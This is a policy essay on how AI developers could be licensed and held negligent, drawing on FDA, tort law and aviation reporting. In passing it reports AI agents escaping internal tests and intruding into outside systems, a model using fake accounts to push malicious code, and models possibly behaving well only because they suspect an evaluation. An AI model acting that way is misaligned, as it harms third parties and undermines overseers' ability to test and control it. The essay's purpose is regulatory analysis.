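Supporters of licensing argue that AI companies should not decide for themselves how much danger the public must accept. Casar said that relying on companies' voluntary commitments and their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry." This is roughly true of products like airliners that can kill hundreds of people at once, but not of every industry, since companies can sell many products without permission.

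Pre-approval also avoids the problem of fines too small to deter a developer. If the regulator refuses to license a model, the developer loses all the revenue it expected from the model. The regulator doesn't have to calculate a penalty or find a violation after the fact.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine how well FDA-style approval would suit frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government decides whether to license the product based partly on the results. They think frontier AI fits this system badly in several ways. A regulator would have to decide what counts as the product, because a developer can keep changing a model and other companies can build on it. The harms are deeply uncertain, and some could affect people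 who don't use the model. Responsibility is also divided among the companies that train, adapt and deploy the model.

A developer can change a model within days of its approval, for example by giving it access to a web browser or training it further. If every change needs approval, the regulator will have a permanent backlog. But if the developer needs approval only once, it can get a license for a harmless version and then sell a dangerous one. The FDA manages this problem partly because a pill's chemical formula stays the same. An AI regulator would have to define which changes require a new application, perhaps by the amount of extra training or by whether a short set of tests shows a new dangerous ability.

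Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments learn from other kinds of AI regulation and improve the available tests, and they don't rule out licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable to licensing and proposes two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and another before deployment. But it lists steps that a government should pursue before applying such a system to frontier models.

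A government also needs people who can judge the applications. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha and colleagues warn that supporters of licensing often overlook its practical difficulties. Agencies have trouble hiring technical staff, and experts don't agree on how to measure qualities such as safety. An agency without a clear standard might approve whatever a confident developer submits, or reject models because its staff don't understand them. More detailed rules also force more choices between conflicting aims, such as openness and security.

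Some of this expertise already exists. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. But most of these devices do a narrow job, such as spotting a disease on a scan, and doctors can check the answer against what happens to the patient. The FDA's record is weaker evidence of whether officials could recognize a general-purpose model that was hiding dangerous aims.

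### The argument that licensing can't contain AI

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach. They argue that training a model with a given ability keeps getting cheaper. A license might cover a handful of companies at first, but within a few years many more people could build an equally capable model, including people abroad and people with no intention of applying for a license. A government would then have to monitor more and more computing or accept that the dangerous ability had spread.

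Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that licensing could concentrate AI development in a few companies. Large companies can afford lawyers and a long wait for approval, whereas a start-up may run out of money. If only a few companies get licenses, many services will depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. They would rather protect potential targets of attack, for example by improving cybersecurity, because those defenses work whichever model an attacker uses.

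This is a strong argument against expecting a license to keep a capability out of circulation forever, but a weaker one against using a license to delay its release. If reviewers find that a model can break into hospitals' computers, a six-month delay could let hospitals fix the flaws before criminals get a comparable model. Whether the delay helps depends on how quickly competitors catch up and whether anyone uses the time to prepare. Delay is most useful against misuse. If the danger is that a developer loses control of its most advanced model, better defenses elsewhere may not be enough, and the few companies building such models are the right ones to supervise.

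Anthropic has long worried that officials will be wrong, and this worry applies more to licensing than to any other state action, because a mistaken refusal can keep a useful model from everyone, while a mistaken penalty costs a developer some money.

### The cost of mistaken approvals and refusals

Suppose developers submit 100 models for approval. Two are dangerous, and each of those has a 1% chance of causing a $5 trillion catastrophe if released, an expected loss of $50 billion. Refusing a model keeps it off the market until the developer has made changes, which costs the developer and its customers $5 billion. The regulator's tests catch 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 10% of safe ones.

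| Decision | Expected number of models | Cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a dangerous model | 0.2 | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| Refuses a dangerous model | 1.8 | $5 billion | $9 billion |
| Refuses a safe model | 9.8 | $5 billion | $49 billion |
| Approves a safe model | 88.2 | $0 | $0 |

Without an approval system, the two dangerous models would have an expected cost of $100 billion. With an approval system, the total expected cost is $68 billion, so the system is worthwhile. A mistaken approval costs ten times as much as a mistaken refusal, but mistaken refusals are 49 times as common, so they cost almost five times as much in total.

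Reviews also take time. If waiting for a decision costs $0.5 billion per model, the 100 reviews add $50 billion and the total rises to $118 billion, which is worse than having no system. In this example, review is better than no system only if waiting costs less than $0.32 billion per model. That is an argument for a short first review that lets most models through, with a longer one for the few that raise concern.

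If the catastrophe were worse and cost $50 trillion, the two dangerous models would have an expected cost of $1 trillion, and approval would become worthwhile even with the slow review, which brings the total to $208 billion. People who disagree about licensing often agree about the regulator's likely mistakes but not about how much a catastrophe would cost.

Officials may not weigh wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals equally. A drug that the FDA should not have approved attracts publicity, but patients rarely know about a drug that could have saved them if it had arrived earlier. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and harmed patients more than it helped them. Other researchers have disputed how much of the decline the law caused. An AI regulator might instead approve too readily, because a developer worth over $1 trillion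 would complain loudly about a refusal, and politicians who see AI as a race with China would probably take its side.

### Dangers that arise before release

Requiring approval only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test. The AI Risk Evaluation Act has the same gap because it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access to a model, so a developer could use an untested model internally indefinitely. The bill covers developers once they take steps to start a training run, so the developer might have to give the Department of Energy information about the model, but the department could not order it to stop using the model.

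Internal use also matters because developers use their models to build better ones. According to Reason, the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models had recently been improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Casar now wants a narrower bill aimed at this kind of self-improvement.

In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The SAFE AI Act would require such tests. It could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require people to keep overseeing the work. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders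 to halt work almost immediately.

Even a rule about internal deployment could miss the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills when they escaped. A regulator would want the results of that kind of test before approving a model, so banning the test until the model was approved would be circular. SB 1047 sensibly exempted training and reasonable evaluation from its ban on unsafe use. The regulator would instead need to approve how the developer runs the test.

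Drug law had a similar gap before 1962. The FDA kept thalidomide off the American market, but the company that wanted to sell it had already sent it to more than 1,000 doctors for supposed trials, and about 20,000 patients took it. At least 17 American babies were born with defects. Companies now have to give the FDA their plans before they test a new drug on people, and the agency can stop a trial that looks too dangerous.

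An AI regulator could do the same for dangerous training runs and tests. Since the model doesn't exist yet, the regulator can instead check whether the test computers are cut off from the internet, whether someone can shut the model down, and how the developer's previous model behaved. These questions are much easier to answer than whether a finished model is safe, and a developer could often answer them in days. The approval would have to lapse if the model turned out more capable than the developer had predicted. Otherwise, the developer could use permission for a modest experiment to run a far more dangerous one.

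## Proving carelessness before an accident

Unless a developer has simply broken a written promise, a judge considering an injunction, an attorney general seeking a fine and a regulator reviewing an application all have to decide whether the developer's precautions are good enough. After an accident, investigators can work backward from the injury to the missing precaution, such as the barrier around the café's hatch. Before an accident, officials have to judge the precautions without an injury to work from. American courts have a formula for judging precautions, which works well for cheap ones but badly for expensive ones against rare disasters.

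### The Learned Hand formula

In January 1944 a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sank. The man employed to look after it had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help while there was still time to pump out the water. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was careless to leave it unattended, and he put the test into algebra. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

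B < P · L

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so lawyers and economists usually take P to mean how much the precaution reduces the probability of harm. P is also an estimate of what might happen, so the formula gives the same answer whether or not the barge sinks. It can therefore be used to judge a developer that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

A precaution that costs $1 billion a year is worth taking against a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion if it cuts the annual probability of the catastrophe by more than 0.01 percentage points ($1 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.0001). A developer that skips the precaution is careless if it would cut the probability from 0.2% to 0.18%, saving an expected $2 billion a year, but can reasonably do without it if it would cut the probability only to 0.195%, saving $0.5 billion.

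Accident records could not show which of these is right. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing an annual risk of 0.2% from one of 0.19% would take about three million combined years of records from developers that use the precaution, and another three million from developers that don't.

The problem shrinks quickly as the precaution gets cheaper:

| Annual cost of the precaution | Cut in annual probability that justifies it | Share of a 0.2% risk |
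|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.00001 points | 0.005% |
| $10 million | 0.0001 points | 0.05% |
| $100 million | 0.001 points | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.01 points | 5% |
| $20 billion | 0.2 points | 100% |

A precaution that costs $10 million has to remove only one two-thousandth of the risk to pass the test. If keeping agents offline during cyberattack tests costs about that much, a judge can see that a developer should do it without a precise estimate of the risk it removes. A precaution that costs more than $20 billion a year can't pass, because that is the whole expected loss. The hard cases are in the upper middle of the table, where experts might agree that a precaution helps but disagree about whether it removes 5% of the risk.

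A precaution can also pass the test even if it probably doesn't work. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it cuts the annual probability by 0.1 points and an 80% chance that it does nothing. The average cut is 0.02 points, worth $2 billion a year, which is twice the cost. But somebody has to justify the 20%, and if an expert put the chance at 5% instead, the precaution would fail the test.

Hand didn't put numbers into his formula. He noted that the harbor was crowded in wartime and the January days were short, and concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. In a case two years later, he wrote that the burden of care was the only one of the three quantities anyone could ever estimate in numbers, and that often even this was impossible.

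When the evidence can't settle the matter, whoever has the burden of proof loses. Suppose experts' estimates of the cut range from 0.002 to 0.05 points, with no good reason to prefer one over another. In an American negligence case, the state would have to show that the true figure is probably above 0.01, and it might well fail. On the same evidence, a developer under Britain's 1974 Act might fail to show that it could not reasonably have done more, which the Act would require it to prove. For expensive precautions, the burden of proof may matter more than the formula.

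### SB 1047's four considerations

California's legislators avoided the arithmetic. Section 22606(b) of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) listed four things for a court to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its safety plan
2. how faithfully it followed the plan
3. whether the plan and the way it carried it out were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with comparably powerful models
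4. the quality and rigor with which it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

All four were "relevant but not conclusive." They concern how the developer went about its work, which a judge can find out from documents and witnesses before anybody is hurt, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

The rest of the bill would have produced much of that evidence. The plan had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. Each year, a senior officer had to sign a statement that included an assessment of the risk that following the plan would not be enough. If the officer wrote that this risk was substantial and the developer kept the model on the market, the developer's own statement would have given the state a good part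 of its case.

In the SB 53 example, the lax developer, which used a biology quiz, does perfectly on the second consideration but badly on the first and fourth. The careful developer, which stopped testing early, falls slightly short on the second but does well on the others.

Anthropic's argument that the field is too young for officials to know what a good plan contains applies most strongly to the first consideration. It applies only partly to the third, because a judge can compare developers without a theory of what makes a model safe. If four developers cut their test computers off from the internet and a fifth doesn't, the fifth should have to explain why.

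Some material for such comparisons already exists. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. A regulator could learn more by asking four companies the same questions than by reading four plans, each written in a company's own terms.

But a developer can be no worse than its rivals and still be careless, if they are all careless. It can also fall short of the best developer without being careless, and penalizing it for the gap would give every company a reason to keep the leader from getting too far ahead.

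### The *T.J. Hooper* and careless industries

In 1932, Hand had ruled on a case involving an industry-wide failure. Two tugs, one named the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when they ran into a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Weather forecasts went out by radio twice a day, and the masters of other tows who had received the forecast took shelter in Delaware Bay. The two tugs had no working radios, but their owner could point out that most tug companies didn't supply radios.

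Hand accepted that common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, but he held that courts must decide for themselves what care requires, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Radios were cheap and already available, and a tug's master could use one to hear storm warnings, so Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them.

Hand's ruling weakens OpenAI's reply to California that every major lab has identified the same challenge. It would also weaken a developer's defense that its government's own tests left out the same precaution. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used to deliberately give agents internet access during cyberattack tests. In August 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations. Such access was standard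 in AISI's tests at the time, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If Hand is right, a precaution can be necessary even when the companies and the government's testers have all left it out.

AISI's response is also evidence of what a careful organization can do. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs them. It was ready to resume most of its testing about two months after reporting the incident. A developer worth a trillion dollars would struggle to argue that such changes are impractical.

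Like the tug's radio in *The T.J. Hooper*, isolation and live monitoring already exist and have been shown to be feasible. Nobody has invented a comparable precaution for a model that hides its aims. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can fault an industry for ignoring an available precaution, but not for failing to discover one. A developer may still be careless in deciding to release a model despite a danger nobody knows how to reduce.

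### What a safety case can prove

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026 and now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before public release. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) takes a similar form. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) rests on numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, and another is that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely."

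Such a document is useful to a court mainly because it shows the developer's reasoning. If a developer claims that its safeguards would stop an attack, an expert can test that claim. A developer that releases a powerful model with no such analysis has plainly done badly on SB 1047's fourth consideration. But a safety case can't supply the missing probability in Hand's formula. Even if everyone understood "very unlikely" to mean less than 1%, the true figure might be 0.5% or 0.001%, a 500-fold difference.

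METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times in 2026 and tended to accept the conclusions while doubting the supporting arguments. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible," but thought several supporting claims were weak. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from a model automating research was very low.

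In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from very low to low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

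A developer's lawyer could quote this review to argue that independent experts found the risk to be low, so the developer had not released a model with an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could reply that the same experts found the investigation inadequate, so the developer had not taken reasonable care to find out. Both could be right, just as a café owner who goes home without checking the hatch is careless about checking even if an employee happens to have shut it.

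Calling a risk "low" also doesn't show whether the developer should have done more. A 0.2% annual risk is low by most people's standards, but if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $20 billion a year, which would justify a lot of precautions.

The conclusion may not hold for long either. If models are safe mainly because they lack certain abilities, the argument fails once they gain those abilities. In November, METR again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk had been low for the models Anthropic had in mid-July, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because there are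 no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. A court could therefore rely on a safety case only for the model and the months it covers.

### Tests that a model may recognize

Tests are better evidence of danger than of safety. When AISI ran its cyberattack test on Mythos 5, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Those runs prove that the model would behave this way in at least some conditions. Once they became known, Anthropic could hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

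A clean result is harder to interpret, since the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A developer may learn little from a passed safety test if a dangerous model can suspect that it is being tested. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of being dangerous. A safe model always passes the test, and a dangerous one that doesn't suspect anything fails nine times out of ten. If a dangerous model never suspects a test, a pass lowers the chance that the new model is dangerous from 1% to about 0.1%. If a dangerous model suspects a test 96% of the time and always behaves well when it does, a pass lowers that chance only to about 0.96%.

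In the worst case, a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 did this, since a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. But XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI already disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains why newer models did better than Mythos 5. A judge would have no good way to choose between the two explanations.

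A developer can supplement its tests by watching what models do in real use. In March, METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. This is sensible evidence, but it isn't available before the first release. Monitoring is also getting less reliable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A developer that relied on a monitoring system last year may need to show that the system still works.

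If a model fails a test, or the developer never ran the test, that can help prove carelessness. A pass can help prove that the developer investigated properly, if the test accounted for the possibility that the model suspected it was being tested. Even then, a pass can't show that the model is safe.

### Outside assessors and the evidence they can't publish

Assessors can judge a developer only on what it lets them see. The October review, which its reviewers called "relatively lightweight," relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it did not veto it or remove anything.

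Access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic can't veto the six-member team's published conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). EconoTimes also cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

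In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports those conclusions. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the question.

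A court can get evidence that the public can't. A judge can order a developer to hand over confidential records, forbid the other side to disclose them, and make the assessors explain their conclusions under oath. An assessor's published report is therefore most useful as a guide to which records a regulator should demand.

The assessors' findings are weaker as a verdict on whether a developer took reasonable care, because assessors don't use the law's definition and their low estimate of risk is still an estimate. Relying on assessors whom developers invite voluntarily is also unfair. A company that opens its records may give the state evidence against itself, while one that admits no assessors has no critical reviews to explain. SB 1047's compulsory audits would have avoided this problem.

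### When a near miss shows carelessness

A near miss is the closest substitute for an accident as evidence of carelessness, because it can reveal a missing precaution without a catastrophe. But even an accident doesn't automatically prove negligence, because careful people sometimes have bad luck.

Some events suggest carelessness by themselves. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passerby, and an English court let the jury infer negligence from that fact, since barrels don't usually fall out of windows if people handle them properly. The state could make the same argument when agents in a supposedly sealed test turn up on the open internet. The developer would then have to explain how a careful company could have let that happen.

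Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real organizations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration," in a letter it later walked back. That explanation may reassure people who worry about a model's aims, but it is close to an admission in a negligence case, because reasonable care requires checking the configuration. Anthropic could better argue that it reasonably relied on its partner, but the state would ask whether anyone at Anthropic had checked the connection.

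A developer's response to an incident is often better evidence of carelessness than the incident itself. If the woman who steps around the open hatch tells the café owner about it and he leaves it open again the next night, he can't claim that he overlooked it. For the same reason, a second escape through a gap the developer knew about shows much more carelessness than the first. The number of incidents alone is weaker evidence. The more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI acknowledged might reflect poor containment, many tests or an unusually thorough search for problems.

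Anthropic's search illustrates the last possibility. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling material for METR, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. The state could fairly criticize Anthropic for missing an intrusion for about seven months, but the evidence for that criticism exists only because Anthropic kept looking.

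### Why penalties can discourage reporting

If developers are fined for every near miss, they have a reason not to look for near misses and an even stronger reason not to report the ones they find. Suppose a law imposes a $1 million fine for a near miss and another $1 million for hiding it, and the state has a 10% chance of discovering a hidden one. Reporting a near miss costs the developer $1 million, while hiding it costs an average of $200,000 (10% of $2 million), so a developer that cares only about fines will hide it.

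The state can change this by raising the fine for hiding a near miss above $9 million, so that hiding it costs more than reporting it. Alternatively, it can waive the fine for the near miss itself when the developer reports it promptly, so that reporting costs nothing and hiding still costs $200,000. The higher fine deters only developers that know about the incident, and it gives developers more reason not to look for incidents. The waiver removes some of the reason not to look, but it lets a careless developer escape a fine it may deserve.

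SB 1047 would have required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general, who could also sue them. Its enforcement section offered no protection to a developer that reported promptly. A company's lawyers would therefore have treated each report as possible evidence against the company, and would probably have worded it to reveal as little as the law allowed.

### Aviation's protected reports

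Aviation faced this problem in the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA responded with a program for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, or a pilot with another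 violation in the previous five years.

The program separates learning from punishment but keeps both. AI regulation could use the same division, with one body collecting reports and another bringing cases. Anonymity would be much harder, though, because there are only a handful of frontier developers, compared with hundreds of thousands of pilots, and anyone in the industry could probably guess which company a detailed report described.

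The FAA's separate program for companies may be a better model. An airline that discloses a violation before the agency discovers it, and fixes the problem, can usually avoid a civil penalty. An AI law could waive the fine for an inadvertent near miss on similar terms, but keep the full penalty for one that a developer hid or allowed to happen again. The state should still be able to order the developer to fix the cause, because an order to disconnect a test computer protects the public without punishing anyone for reporting. Outsiders whose systems the agents damaged should also keep their right to sue.

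The legislature would have to decide whether an attack like the one on Hugging Face is a near miss or an accident. An intrusion into someone else's servers arguably should count as an accident, but then a developer would get no protection for reporting it. The lack of protection would have made little difference in July, since it was Hugging Face that told OpenAI about the attack. Protection matters more for incidents that outsiders might never notice, like the one from January that Anthropic found in its own transcripts.
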